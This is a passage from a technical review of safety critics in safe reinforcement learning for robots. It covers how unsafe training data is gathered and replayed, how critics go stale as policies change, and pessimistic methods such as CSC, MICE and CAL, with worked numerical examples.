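Even so, the method worked well when Yang and colleagues tested it in 14 environments from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. Eight involve navigation around hazards, and six involve walking, running or swimming under a speed limit. Violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly every environment without the second policy, and adding it made them roughly ten times as common in most environments. In a task where a simple robot drives to a goal, violating steps per episode fell from 0.61 to 0.09,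 while the reward barely changed. For a hopping robot, violating steps fell from 2.2 to 0.33. In a pushing task, the drop from 0.78 to 0.44 was smaller than the variation between the five training runs.

More unsafe data did not always help. In eight of the environments, violations under Yang and colleagues' usual settings averaged 0.3% of those under PPO, a standard learning method without safety constraints. Violations rose to 2% of PPO's when the second policy became active as soon as half of the samples looked safe, and to 6% when the KL limit was 10 instead of 5. With the higher KL limit, a simulated car that had to push an object also almost stopped earning reward. Yang and colleagues suspect that the second policy's data had become too different from the task policy's. Violations seem to be most useful when they resemble accidents that the task policy could plausibly have.

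The method is only suitable for simulators, because on a real robot a policy that looks for accidents would cause real ones. Yang and colleagues say that training in the real world would need additional techniques to keep exploration safe.

### Other sources of unsafe data

Engineers have several other ways to obtain failures, and each creates its own distribution shift.

| Source | Cost | Difference from normal use |
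|---|---|---|
| Staged collisions | Wear and damage, staff time | A script or a person chooses the approach |
| Near-failures and slow runs | Staff time, little damage | No harmful outcome, or a boundary in a different place |
| Simulation | Building the simulator, computing time | Simplified physics and images |
| Random behaviour | Many accidents unless simulated | Clumsier than the task policy |
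| Earlier versions of the policy | None if the data were kept | Accidents the current policy may no longer have |
| Frequent replay of old failures | Almost none | No new situations, and failure looks too common |

Thananjeyan and colleagues staged collisions before the task policy began to learn. In the navigation tasks, a script placed the agent at a random spot and drove it into the nearest obstacle. In another simulated task, a gripper had to pull out a block without toplling its neighbours. The script guided the gripper to the block and added noise to its movements once it was close. Of the 20,000 steps collected this way, 363 violated the constraint. The surgical robot's dataset had 649 violations in 6,000 steps.

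When Thananjeyan and colleagues skipped training on these sets in the block task, the system performed much worse. When they kept this training but stopped updating the critic and fallback policy afterwards, performance fell much less. Using 1,000 of the 20,000 steps was enough for good results. If violations were as common in those steps as in the full set, there would be about 18 of them, so a small set can be enough if it is collected specifically to include unsafe behavior.

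The surgical robot is a counterexample. Almost 11% of the steps in its dataset were violations, yet when the robot later hit obstacles, the critic had usually failed to call the fallback policy, unlike in most of the other tasks. A critic may learn little about grazing an obstacle on the way to a target from a script that heads for the nearest one. The small dataset and the coarse camera images (48 by 64 pixels) are equally plausible explanations.

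If the task policy learns from the same recordings as the safety critic, it shouldn't copy the staged failures. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore uses recorded collisions only to lower the estimated value of unsafe actions, and trains the policy to imitate successful runs.

A supervisor can avoid damage by stopping each run just before an accident. This gives data close to the safety boundary, but every recorded outcome is harmless, as with the operators described by Xue and colleagues. Counting each intervention as a failure supplies the missing failure labels, but the critic then learns where the supervisor chose to intervene, which may be well short of where the danger begins.

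Srinivasan and colleagues suggest collecting failures where they do little harm, for example with a slow-moving robot, and then transferring the critic to the real task. But the boundary between safe and unsafe states depends on speed. Under constant braking, the small car on the race track needs 0.6 metres to stop from full speed but only 0.15 metres from half speed. A critic trained at half speed without speed as an input will classify everything beyond 0.15 metres as safe, even when the car is at full speed. If speed is an input, the critic still has to extrapolate from slow runs to fast ones.

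In simulation, failures use up only computing time. One of Yang and colleagues' training runs, with two million steps, took about two hours. The USB arm, at ten steps a second, would need 56 hours for the same number of steps, not counting repairs. However, a bump that is harmless in simulation may be harmful in reality. Ju and colleagues randomise the physical properties of their simulated robot during training, which makes a real robot's properties more likely to fall within the range covered. They warn that a filter that relies on the simulator's equations can correct an action in the wrong direction when real dynamics differ from simulated ones.

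Random behaviour is the simplest way to produce accidents. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) first trained a critic on data from a robot that moved at random, then trained a fallback policy, and then a task policy. In the paper's navigation environment, the resulting system earned more reward and broke fewer rules than one without safety measures. However, a critic trained this way estimates the danger of each move as if the robot will act at random afterwards, so it can raise false alarms on careful moves. Random movement also seldom reaches situations that require skill, such as a robot arm holding a USB connector a millimetre above the slot.

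Early versions of a policy fail more often than the final one, and training produces their data anyway. Uesato and colleagues used such data to train a network that predicts from the humanoid's starting pose whether it will fall. They then tested the final agent in the poses the network rated most dangerous. They typically found a fall after 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 when they chose poses at random. The early agents' failures therefore helped predict where the final agent would fail.

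This works only if the two agents fail in similar ways, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that their search only needs to rank poses correctly. If the network overestimates the risk of every pose by a factor of a hundred, the most dangerous pose still ranks first. A run-time filter also needs accurate risk estimates, and a critic trained on a weak agent's failures will tend to estimate risk too high.

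### Replaying rare failures

If new failures are too expensive, an engineer can use the recorded ones more often. *Prioritised replay* draws step i from the record with probability

$$P_i=\frac{|\delta_i|^{\alpha}}{\sum_j|\delta_j|^{\alpha}}$$

where δ is the gap between the critic's score and its target. The exponent α runs from 0, which makes all steps equally likely, to 1. Suppose the record contains ten failures with an error of 0.9 and 9,990 ordinary steps with an error of 0.01. With α = 1, failures make up 8% of the draws instead of 0.1%.

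*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses this method because the risk costs in its driving tasks are nearly always close to zero, with occasional spikes. Its priority combines the error in predicted cost with the error in predicted reward, so ordinary driving can also get a high priority if its reward is poorly predicted. A failure's priority also falls once the critic predicts its cost accurately. In the example, if the error on the ten failures drops to 0.01, they return to 0.1% of the draws, and the critic can start to forget them.

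Ju and colleagues avoid this by storing safe and unsafe steps separately and taking a fixed share of every batch from each store. Old falls remain in the training data even after the robot improves and stops falling, which is meant to keep the critic from forgetting earlier kinds of failure. Their main results compare whole systems, so it is unclear how much the separate stores contribute.

Replaying failures often can distort the critic's scores. Suppose 1% of all recorded steps are unsafe, but training takes half of each batch from the unsafe ones. This multiplies the odds of harm by 99, so an action that leads to harm 1% of the time will look as if it does so half the time. Importance weights can undo the distortion, as they do in prioritised replay, but they also reduce the influence of each replayed failure. *Replay For Safety* (2021) instead uses the distortion, choosing which experiences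 to replay so that the learned policy becomes more cautious, without changing the objective or needing expert advice.

No replay scheme adds new situations. Yang and colleagues argue that reweighting has limited value when the record contains few violations, and the humanoid experiment gives this some support. When Uesato and colleagues restarted the final agent from poses that had led to falls during training, they typically needed 10,000 episodes to see another fall, compared with 33 when they used the network that generalised from those falls. In the car example, replaying the crash at 0 metres a thousand times won't change the score of 0.5 at half a metre, and synthetic samples interpolated between the two recorded distances would only repeat the straight-line guess.

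## Choosing whose behaviour the critic predicts, and keeping it current

A safety critic estimates how dangerous an action is if a particular policy acts afterwards, so its scores become outdated when that policy changes. Suppose a walking robot approaches a ledge, where it either turns away or walks off. A cautious policy turns away 99% of the time, so the danger of approaching is 0.01 (with no discount). If the robot is then trained for speed and turns away only 70% of the time, the danger rises to 0.30. The stored critic still outputs 0.01, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 lets the robot approach. A check for unfamiliar inputs would not flag the error, because the robot has approached this ledge many times before.

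The opposite change causes false alarms. If the policy becomes more careful but the critic still outputs the old score of 0.30, the filter blocks an approach that is now nearly harmless.

### What expires and what doesn't

A recorded step (state, action, cost and next state) stays valid when the policy changes, as long as the physics stays the same, but a recorded outcome also depends on what the old policy did afterwards. A critic that bootstraps can therefore update its score for the ledge without new data. At the edge, walking on has a danger of 1 and turning away has a danger of 0. The backup takes the next action from the current policy, which walks on with probability 0.30, so the target for approaching becomes 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.30. This works only if the record contains enough steps off the edge for the critic to score that action correctly.

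A critic trained on complete outcomes lacks this advantage. Ju and colleagues label each state by whether the robot fell within the next H steps, using data often collected by an exploratory or partly trained policy. They give less weight to falls that came many steps later because they consider those labels less reliable. This weighting should also reduce the effect of outdated labels, since a later fall depends on more of the old policy's choices.

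A simple bound shows how quickly scores can expire. Suppose the critic predicts the probability of a failure during the next H policy actions, and that in every state the old and new policies differ by at most η. (This is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of actions.) Then

$$\left|Q^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s,a)-Q^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)\right|\;\le\;1-(1-\eta)^{H}$$

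because the outcomes can differ only if the policies choose differently at some point. With η = 0.01, the correct score can change by up to 0.70 over 120 actions, the length of a USB run, but only by 0.06 over six. A critic with a short look-ahead depends less on the policy, though it also misses accidents that build up slowly.

### Four policies the critic could describe

An engineer can choose whose behaviour the critic assumes after the action. In the ledge example, suppose the fast policy still turns away 70% of the time and a random policy turns away half the time. Suppose also that the filter rejects every step off the edge, and that the fallback policy then turns the robot away 98% of the time.

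| Policy after the action | Danger of approaching | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current task policy | 0.30 | Gives the risk of the policy alone | Expires at every policy update |
| Task policy with filter and fallback | 0.006 | Matches what the robot really does | Expires when any of its parts changes |
| Random exploratory policy | 0.50 | Never expires, and supplies many accidents | Describes behaviour the robot won't show |
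| Safest possible policy | 0 | Never expires, and leaves the task policy most freedom | Assumes a perfect escape |

All four scores are correct, but a threshold of 0.1 blocks the approach for two of them and allows it for the other two. If the critic predicts only the task policy's behaviour, the filter blocks the approach even though the fallback policy would almost certainly have prevented a fall. Such a critic makes more sense as a training constraint, where the aim is to make the task policy itself safe.

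The filtered combination is the most realistic choice, but it makes the scores the critic should give depend partly on the critic's own filtering. If an engineer relaxes the threshold enough that the filter allows steps off the edge, the danger of approaching it rises from 0.006 to 0.30, although neither policy has changed.

The true danger can be higher than the random policy's score of 0.50. A policy pursuing a reward beyond the ledge may walk off every time, which makes the danger 1. Random steps also tend to cancel out, so a random policy seldom travels far, and its critic can give a low score several metres from a hazard that a goal-directed policy would soon reach.

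The score for the safest possible policy is useful only if the real fallback policy is nearly as safe. If the fallback policy fails half the time, the true danger of approaching is 0.15, but the score is still 0.

### SQRL and the filtered policy

In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues had SQRL's critic predict the behaviour of the filtered policy, because a training record contains data from many policies, including clumsy early ones. A cautious action may look dangerous in that data because a reckless one followed it. If the critic assumes that the filter will block later reckless actions, it scores the cautious action more fairly.

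In SQRL, the task policy proposes several actions, the filter removes those above the threshold, and the robot takes one of the rest. If none is left, it takes the action with the lowest score instead of switching to a separate fallback policy. During *pretraining*, the robot practises an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, and picks actions just below the threshold to learn where the boundary lies. During *fine-tuning*, it learns a harder task while the pretrained critic filters its actions and adds a penalty for risky proposals to the policy's training objective.

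Srinivasan and colleagues departed from the theory by taking the next action in the backup from the unfiltered policy, although the filtered policy collected the data. They did this because the critic rated most actions as dangerous early in pretraining, so a filter based on it would have rejected nearly all of them. They also trained the critic on a small store of recent runs, which gave better estimates of failure than the full record.

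The critic was also tested to see whether it still worked after the task changed. A simulated four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. With the critic, it fell in about 5% of episodes during fine-tuning, about a third as often as without one. In the navigation task with the lava pits, the failure rate was 1%. A simulated hand that had to turn a cube further than in practice dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method, but the version without a critic did better at the task.

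These results are encouraging, but the changes were small, and the critic predicted failures only a short way ahead. With the discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1 used for the robot and the hand, even a failure that is certain to happen crosses the threshold only six steps in advance. By the bound above, such a critic should be fairly insensitive to changes in the policy. SQRL's safety guarantee also assumes that the pretraining data cover every state and action that occurs in fine-tuning, which is the condition most likely to fail when a robot learns something new.

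The published fine-tuning procedure keeps the critic's weights fixed. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested the four-legged robot with and without further training of the critic on fresh runs. Further training made falls rarer in pretraining and gave a much higher reward in fine-tuning, which they attribute to a less pessimistic critic. In that experiment, an outdated critic did harm mainly by making the robot too cautious.

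### A critic of random behaviour

In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of scoring danger for a simulated robot that drives around obstacles. The scores came from the critic of a random policy, the critic of a recovery policy that had learned to minimise its own expected cost, and the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a real robot wouldn't normally know. They used each score to train a fallback policy and then to filter a task policy while it learned.

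The random policy's critic gave more reward and fewer violations than the distance score, and the recovery policy's critic gave less reward and more violations than either. In maps of the scores, the random policy's scores fell off evenly in all directions around an obstacle, while the recovery policy's were uneven, which may explain the difference between the two critics. Wang and colleagues think the distance score did worse than the random policy's critic because it ignores the action. A robot one metre from a wall gets the same score whether it drives towards the wall or away from it.

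The result doesn't show that random behaviour is the best thing to predict. The recovery policy's critic may have had too few collisions to learn from (the safety paradox), and the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of which policy the critic predicts. To separate them, an engineer could train both critics on the same random data and change only the policy that supplies the next action in the backup. The comparison also covers only one environment, where a few random moves near an obstacle are enough to cause a collision.

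### A critic of the safest possible policy

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, built a critic that assumes the best available behaviour after each action. It predicts a discounted sum of safety rewards, so high means safe. The robot earns up to 1 per step, depending on its distance from the unsafe region. If it enters the region at step t, it receives

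$$-\frac{1}{\gamma^{t}(1-\gamma)}$$

The factor γᵗ in the denominator cancels the discount, so a late failure counts as much as an early one. The penalty then always outweighs the rewards the robot can collect before it fails. A perfect critic scores a state above zero if the robot can stay safe from there, and below zero if failure is inevitable.

Because the correct scores don't depend on the task policy, the filter should also work with policies that weren't used to train it. Sue and colleagues tested this on a simulated car whose shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden circle. With the filter, three policies trained by other learning methods were safe in 98.8%, 100% and 100% of episodes, and a random policy was safe in 100%. Without the filter, the original task policy was safe in 1.7%.

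However, the filter reduced the original policy's average return from 46 to 7, although some of the 46 came from driving through the circle. The best threshold in simulation was about 67 instead of the theoretical zero. A real silicone limb, which bends when heated coils contract, needed a threshold of 90. This was because the simulator that supplied the training data was wrong by about 15 degrees on average, and the limb was only allowed to bend 30. The filter kept the limb within its limits but was very conservative. Sue and colleagues also warn of deadlocks when the task and safety conflict strongly.

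In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with a critic based on reachability analysis (with the sign reversed, so that positive means harm). Their filter is a network that changes a proposed action as little as possible while keeping the critic's score acceptable. They froze a trained filter and trained a new task policy through it. In a simple task where a moving point must stay near the centre although the reward lies outside, 99.98% of the episodes in which safety was possible at the start were safe, and in a simulated car task the figure was 100%. The returns were close to those of policies trained together with their filters.

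This is the most direct evidence that a critic can keep working after its original task policy is replaced, but a second experiment shows that it still depends on its training data. Zhang and colleagues normally let the fallback policy take control during some training runs, so that the critic learns what happens after its actions. When they replaced these runs with ordinary filtered ones, safety fell to 83.87% in the point task and 97.66% in the car task. Judging by the spread in the point task, two of its three runs were probably almost always safe and the other was safe only about half the time. A critic that assumes the best escape has to be trained on examples of escapes, which a good task policy rarely produces.

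These critics are also prone to extrapolation error, so Zhang and colleagues penalised fallback actions for their humanoid robot that differed from the recorded ones. A new task policy can still visit states where the critic had been wrong all along.

### How the policy and the critic mislead each other

A critic that describes the current policy is harder to get right, because the policy learns from the critic and the critic learns from the policy's data. This can go wrong in the ledge example as follows.

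1. The fastest route runs along the ledge, and the critic gives it a danger of 0.01. The policy update makes that route more likely.
2. The robot now passes the ledge faster and closer to the edge than before. The record hardly covers these states, so the critic extrapolates.
3. Some of its scores are too low, and the minimisation bias moves the policy towards those actions.
4. Most passes end without a fall. They earn a high reward and enter the record as harmless, so both the policy and the critic treat the route as a good one.
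5. Falls gradually accumulate in the record. The critic's score rises above the threshold, and the policy retreats.

Gao and colleagues saw frequent violations during training and attribute them to the middle of this loop. Wu and colleagues add that reusing old data makes the problem worse.

The loop can start again when the policy retreats from danger. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that agents kept returning to catastrophes they had already learned to avoid, even in toy problems. Once an agent avoids a catastrophe, safe experience replaces the recorded catastrophes in its memory. When the last of them is gone, training no longer keeps the network's values low for those states. If training samples all recordings equally, keeping every one only delays the problem, because catastrophes make up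 a shrinking share of them.

In *Trial without Error* (2017), an agent's probability of taking a known catastrophic action still fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3 after it had mastered the Atari game Pong. The rate of catastrophic attempts fell only when the experimenters set the learning rate to zero. These agents had no separate safety critic, but one that trains on its policy's latest data can forget in the same way.

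### Small policy steps

One way to slow the loop is to limit how much the policy can change in each update. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* limits the KL divergence between successive policies to δ and proves that, with high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

$$\chi+\zeta+P-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma},\qquad P=\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{2\delta}$$

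Here χ is the permitted chance of failure, ζ is the error from measuring failures on a finite sample, and Δ is the critic's deliberate overestimate of danger. ε_C is the largest change in expected danger, over all states, when the new policy, rather than the old one, chooses a single action. P is the penalty for changing the policy, and cutting δ to a quarter of its value halves P.

The bound is far too loose to set δ in practice. With γ = 0.99, ε_C = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, P is 14, which is no limit on a probability because probabilities can't exceed 1. To bring P down to 0.03, δ would have to be about 0.00000005. The bound also can't prevent failures caused by a bad critic at the start. In the paper's simulated robot tasks, quite a few failures occurred early in training even with χ set to zero, and the failure rate dropped below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes.

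Experiments support small steps better than the bound does. *SLowRL* (2026) restricts fine-tuning of a walking robot's policy to low-rank updates, which change the network's weights in only a few directions. None of the four runs had a fall, collision or other mechanical failure. Unrestricted updates averaged 7.5 failures for trotting and 17.5 for jumping with a safety mechanism, and 14.25 and 69 without it. The starting policy was deliberately fragile, which favours gentle updates, so the advantage may be smaller for a sturdier policy.

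*SafeAdapt* (2026) goes further and confines updates to a region of the policy's parameters in which every policy is safe. This avoids relying on a critic that may be out of date, but it requires knowing which actions are unsafe in the states that matter. Under an ordinary step limit, a hundred updates that each change 0.1% of the policy's choices can still change up to 10% in total, so small steps help only if the critic is updated as the policy changes.

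### Recent data, old data and importance weights

Suppose the record contains 1,000 approaches to the ledge by the cautious policy, ten of which ended in a fall, and the critic learns from complete outcomes. The fast policy now adds new approaches, and 30% of them end in a fall. If all approaches count equally, the average fall rate reaches the threshold of 0.1 only after 450 new approaches and 135 falls. If the critic uses only the latest 100 approaches, the rate reaches the threshold after about 31 new approaches and nine falls.

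But if the memory holds only the latest 100 approaches, there is a 37% chance that it will contain no falls after the policy becomes cautious again. To prevent this, Lipton and colleagues permanently store states that came shortly before a catastrophe and draw half of every training batch from them. On toy problems, their agents then avoided catastrophes indefinitely. Gao and colleagues instead store only unsafe states that the previous policy visited, and limit how much each update changes the policy so that these states stay relevant.

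Whether to keep old data depends on the critic. If outcome labels are stored permanently, a state can stay marked as dangerous long after the policy has learned to handle it. A critic that bootstraps can be trained on old steps, because their targets can be recomputed. There is even less reason to discard old steps if the critic predicts the behaviour of the safest possible policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep unsafe steps in a large store while the task policy changes.

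Importance weights can also bring old outcomes up to date. The new policy is 30 times as likely as the old one to walk off the ledge, so each of the ten recorded falls gets a weight of 30. The estimated danger is then 10 × 30 / 1,000 = 0.30, with no new falls needed. However, the estimate depends on only ten falls, and its standard error is 0.09. With 100 recorded approaches, the standard error would be 0.30, and there would again be a 37% chance of no falls to reweight. If the old policy never walked off, no weight can correct the estimate. The method therefore works best for small policy changes near well-recorded failures.

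Reducing forgetting doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tested two methods designed to prevent forgetting, one that replayed old experience and one that penalised changes to weights that had mattered for earlier tasks. Both forgot less than standard safe learning methods but had higher total costs. A version that combined such a penalty with a safety objective had the lowest cost and the second-lowest forgetting, but lost some reward.

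### When to retrain the critic

Suppose each policy update raises the true danger of an action by x, and the critic's training then closes a fraction α of the gap between its score and the true danger. The gap settles at

$$\frac{x(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

If x = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the score stays 0.09 too low, which is enough to hide a serious hazard. With α = 0.5, it stays only 0.01 too low. To reduce this error, an engineer can slow the policy's updates, train the critic more often, or pause the policy's updates until the critic catches up. More training on the same data helps only where that data covers the new policy's actions.

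SQRL's pretraining alternates between training the policy and collecting new runs for the critic. For robots that keep learning after pretraining, the survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes a method that penalises changes to important policy parameters while the cost estimates keep adapting. The survey also recommends checking those estimates against current physical conditions before any further exploration, and stopping if no safe trial is available.

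It also helps to train the task policy to propose fewer actions that the filter has to change. Ju and colleagues add a term to the policy's training objective that discourages such proposals. Zhang and colleagues train the policy on the results of its filtered actions. When they trained it without the filter, the car's return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and its safety rate from 100% to 98.4%. They suspect that the policy's many unsafe proposals also made the filter harder to train.

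The most direct check for an outdated critic is to hold the policy fixed and compare the critic's scores with what happens. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 episodes for each comparison, which would take the USB arm 3 hours and 20 minutes, not counting resets. That is too long to repeat after every update. A check at a few chosen states needs much less data. If the true danger at the ledge is 0.30, ten approaches have an 85% chance of producing at least two falls, compared with 0.4% if it is 0.01. Ten approaches would therefore be enough to show that the stored score is wrong, but a real robot would fall about three times in the process.

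## Training the critic to overestimate danger

When accidents are too scarce to teach a critic where danger begins, an engineer can train it with *pessimism*, which means deliberately raising predicted danger where the critic may be wrong. A stricter threshold, by contrast, treats all actions alike. Suppose the critic scores a dangerous, untried fast push at 0.10 and a harmless, well-recorded push at 0.12. Any threshold that rejects the fast push also rejects the harmless one. Pessimism can raise the fast push's score to 0.40 and leave the harmless push at 0.12, so that a threshold of 0.15 rejects the fast push and allows the harmless one.

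The hard part is finding where the critic may be wrong. Some methods check for actions missing from the training data, some for states that resemble past accidents, and some for disagreement among several critics.

### Actions that the record lacks

The method in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, CSC, adapts conservative Q-learning, which keeps predicted rewards low for actions that a fixed dataset doesn't contain. CSC reverses the sign and raises predicted danger. Its critic learns by minimising

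$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\right)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\left[\bigl(Q(s,a)-T(s,a)\bigr)^2\right]$$

averaged over recorded states s. D is the record, π is the current policy and T is the usual target from the backup. The squared error is ordinary training. The other term falls when the critic gives higher scores to actions the policy would choose now, or lower scores to recorded actions. The weight α sets its strength.

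Suppose that in one state, 80% of the recorded pushes are gentle and 20% are fast, but the policy now chooses fast pushes 60% of the time. The scores already equal their targets, so ordinary training would not change them. With α = 0.05, the slope of the loss is 0.05 × (0.20 − 0.60) = −0.02 for the fast push and 0.05 × (0.80 − 0.40) = +0.02 for the gentle one. Training moves each score against its slope, so a step size of 1 raises the fast push's score by 0.02 and lowers the gentle push's score by 0.02.

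| Push | Share of record | Share of policy's choices | Score before | After one update | After many updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 80% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.025 |
| Fast | 20% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

As the scores leave their targets, the squared error pulls them back. If the targets stay fixed, each score settles at

$$Q(s,a)=T(s,a)+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{D(a|s)}-1\right)$$

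where D(a|s) is the action's share of the record in that state. The average danger of the policy's choices rises from 0.20 to 0.25. For an action that the record lacks altogether, nothing pulls the score back, and it climbs until it reaches the cap of 1.

The formula also shows that CSC is pessimistic only on average. It lowers the score of any recorded action that the policy now chooses less often. If the record contains a staged collision that the policy never repeats, the collision's score settles at 1 − α, so a certain crash scores only 0.5 at the published setting of α = 0.5. A real network shares its weights between actions and won't follow the formula exactly, but combining CSC with deliberately collected failures still requires care.

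### What the guarantee requires

CSC's bound on each new policy's chance of failure, introduced above with small policy steps, depends on Δ, the critic's average overestimate. The proof starts from the run-time filter, which passes an action only if its score is at most

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-\hat V)$$

where χ is the permitted chance of failure and V̂ is the failure rate in the previous batch of episodes. This keeps the estimated increase in danger within the unused part of the failure budget. Because the critic overestimates by Δ, the true increase is smaller. The limit on policy steps then bounds the extra danger from states that the new policy visits more often than the old one did.

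The guarantee therefore needs an overestimate large enough for Δ/(1 − γ) to exceed P, the penalty for changing the policy. In the paper's worst case, with its settings of γ = 0.99 and a step limit of δ = 0.01, Δ would have to exceed 28, but the critic's scores can't exceed 1. Even if no policy update changed the expected danger of a single action by more than 0.01, Δ would still have to exceed 0.14.

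Small policy steps also weaken the pessimism. If the record came entirely from the previous policy, the formula above would give an overestimate of only about 2αδ, or 0.01. Older data in the record would increase it. The paper's condition on α also becomes stricter as successive policies become more alike. Under another theorem, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps if χ shrinks over time, but the proof depends on the same overestimate.

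The filter also departs from the theory. With χ = 0.03 and a previous failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the previous failure rate was above 0.03, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. To keep the robot from waiting forever, the program samples at most 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest score, even if that score is above the threshold. Taking the lowest score favours actions whose danger the critic underestimates, which is the minimisation bias that pessimism should counter.

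CSC still worked well in five simulated tasks, which involved steering around traps, pushing a block and walking on four legs. It had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods and learned the tasks about as well or better. The closest comparison, a safety critic with an ensemble of 20 networks instead of the extra loss term, also reached nearly zero failures, but later in training. Adding 1,000 steps labelled safe or unsafe to the record beforehand reduced CSC's failures further in a car-navigation task.

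The pessimism's contribution is less clear. Values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for α gave nearly the same performance, although by the formula they should produce very different scores. Much of the performance may have come from the filter and the small policy steps.

### States that resemble past accidents

Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, raises the predicted danger of a state according to its distance from the ten nearest unsafe states in its memory of the previous policy's runs. The added cost is

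$$c^{I}=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{l_i^2+\xi}}$$

where lᵢ is the distance to the i-th stored state and ξ is 0.001. Before MICE rescales it, this cost is about 3.2 if all ten states match exactly, 0.95 if they are 0.1 away and 0.10 if they are 1 away. The critic's target becomes c + βcᴵ + γ𝔼[Q(s′, a′)], so the warning also spreads to earlier states through bootstrapping.

The factor β keeps the addition from growing too large. After update n it becomes

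$$\beta'=\max\left\{0,\;\gamma^{n}\left(\beta-\frac{\eta\,e}{c^{I}}\right)\right\}$$

where η is the learning rate and e is the critic's estimate minus the true cost, which MICE approximates from the current policy's episodes. Suppose β = 1, η = 0.1, cᴵ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. If the critic overestimates by 0.20 at the tenth update, β falls to 0.87. If it underestimates by 0.20, the bracket rises to 1.04, but γ¹⁰ is 0.90, so β still falls to 0.94.

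The added cost fades by design, because the proof that the critic converges to the true cost requires the addition to vanish. The proof also assumes that the scores are stored in a table and that every action, including harmful ones, is tried infinitely many times in every state. But Gao and colleagues' limit on constraint violations is stricter than CPO's only by the discounted sum of the added costs, so this advantage disappears as β fades.

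The experiments cover four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, with six runs of ten million steps per method. MICE exceeded its cost limit much less than standard methods and earned similar or better rewards. In the running tasks it stayed within the limit throughout training, though a limit of 25 still allows some harmful steps. The critic's underestimate of cost shrank towards zero. Taking the higher of two critics' estimates also reduced the underestimate but didn't remove it.

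Gao and colleagues also replaced the remembered costs with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Rewards fell, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. This is good evidence that it matters where a method adds danger, not only how much it adds.

MICE is weakest against hazards unlike any in its memory. Suppose an exact match with its memory adds 0.50 to a score, and the critic gives 0.10 to three actions whose true danger is 0.80. Counting only the immediate addition, the results are as follows.

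| Distance to the remembered accidents | Added danger | Score | With a threshold of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Rejected |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Rejected |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.116 | Passed |

Beyond a distance of about 0.3, MICE misses the hazard just as an ordinary critic would. The correction to β doesn't help, because it uses episodes from the current policy and so can't detect underestimates in states that the policy hasn't visited.

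The navigation tasks test this only mildly. They place hazards at random, so MICE has to recognise a hazard in a new place, but the agent's sensors give similar readings wherever the hazard is. The experiments don't introduce a new kind of hazard after the memory has formed.

MICE's measure of similarity also depends on the raw inputs, because it compresses states with a random projection that roughly preserves distances. For the USB arm, a change in lighting might alter the camera images more than a dangerous increase in force alters the sensor readings. A familiar hazard could then look new under different lighting, and a dangerous push could look like a safe one.

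Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing datasets where accidents are too expensive. They also suggest storing states with a high expected cost, which would help when cost signals are noisy. If the critic estimated that cost, though, the hazards it underestimates would never enter the memory.

### Scores on which several critics disagree

Wu and colleagues' method, CAL, trains four to six critics on the same data, starting from different random weights. It then uses an upper confidence estimate of the cost,

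$$Q_{\text{upper}}(s,a)=\bar{Q}(s,a)+k\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where Q̄ is the critics' average score, σ is their standard deviation and k is usually 0.5. If four critics score a fast push at 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50, the average is 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.16. The upper estimate is then 0.38, or 0.62 with k = 2. If all four critics give 0.10, it stays at 0.10, however wrong they are.

CAL uses the upper estimate to update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ on cost, but trains each critic on its own ordinary target, so the safety margin doesn't build up through bootstrapping. The margin can build up in MICE. With a discount of 0.99, an extra cost of 0.01 at every step eventually adds 1.0 to the score.

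The margin should shrink as the critics see more data and begin to agree. To speed this up, CAL keeps the policy close to its cost limit d, so that new data accumulate there. It replaces λ in the policy update with

$$\tilde{\lambda}=\max\left\{0,\;\lambda+\kappa\,(Q_{\text{upper}}-d)\right\}$$

With λ = 20, κ = 10 and a limit of 25, an estimated cost of 26 raises the penalty weight to 30, and an estimate of 24 lowers it to 10. Because the weight changes as soon as the policy crosses the limit, the policy swings less between reckless and overly careful behaviour.

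Wu and colleagues tested the margin by setting k to zero. Violations rose considerably, and in two navigation tasks the policy never settled within its cost limit. Setting k too high reduced the reward. Without the adjustment to λ, performance fluctuated widely. These tests are clearer evidence for pessimism than CSC's comparisons because each changed only one part of the method.

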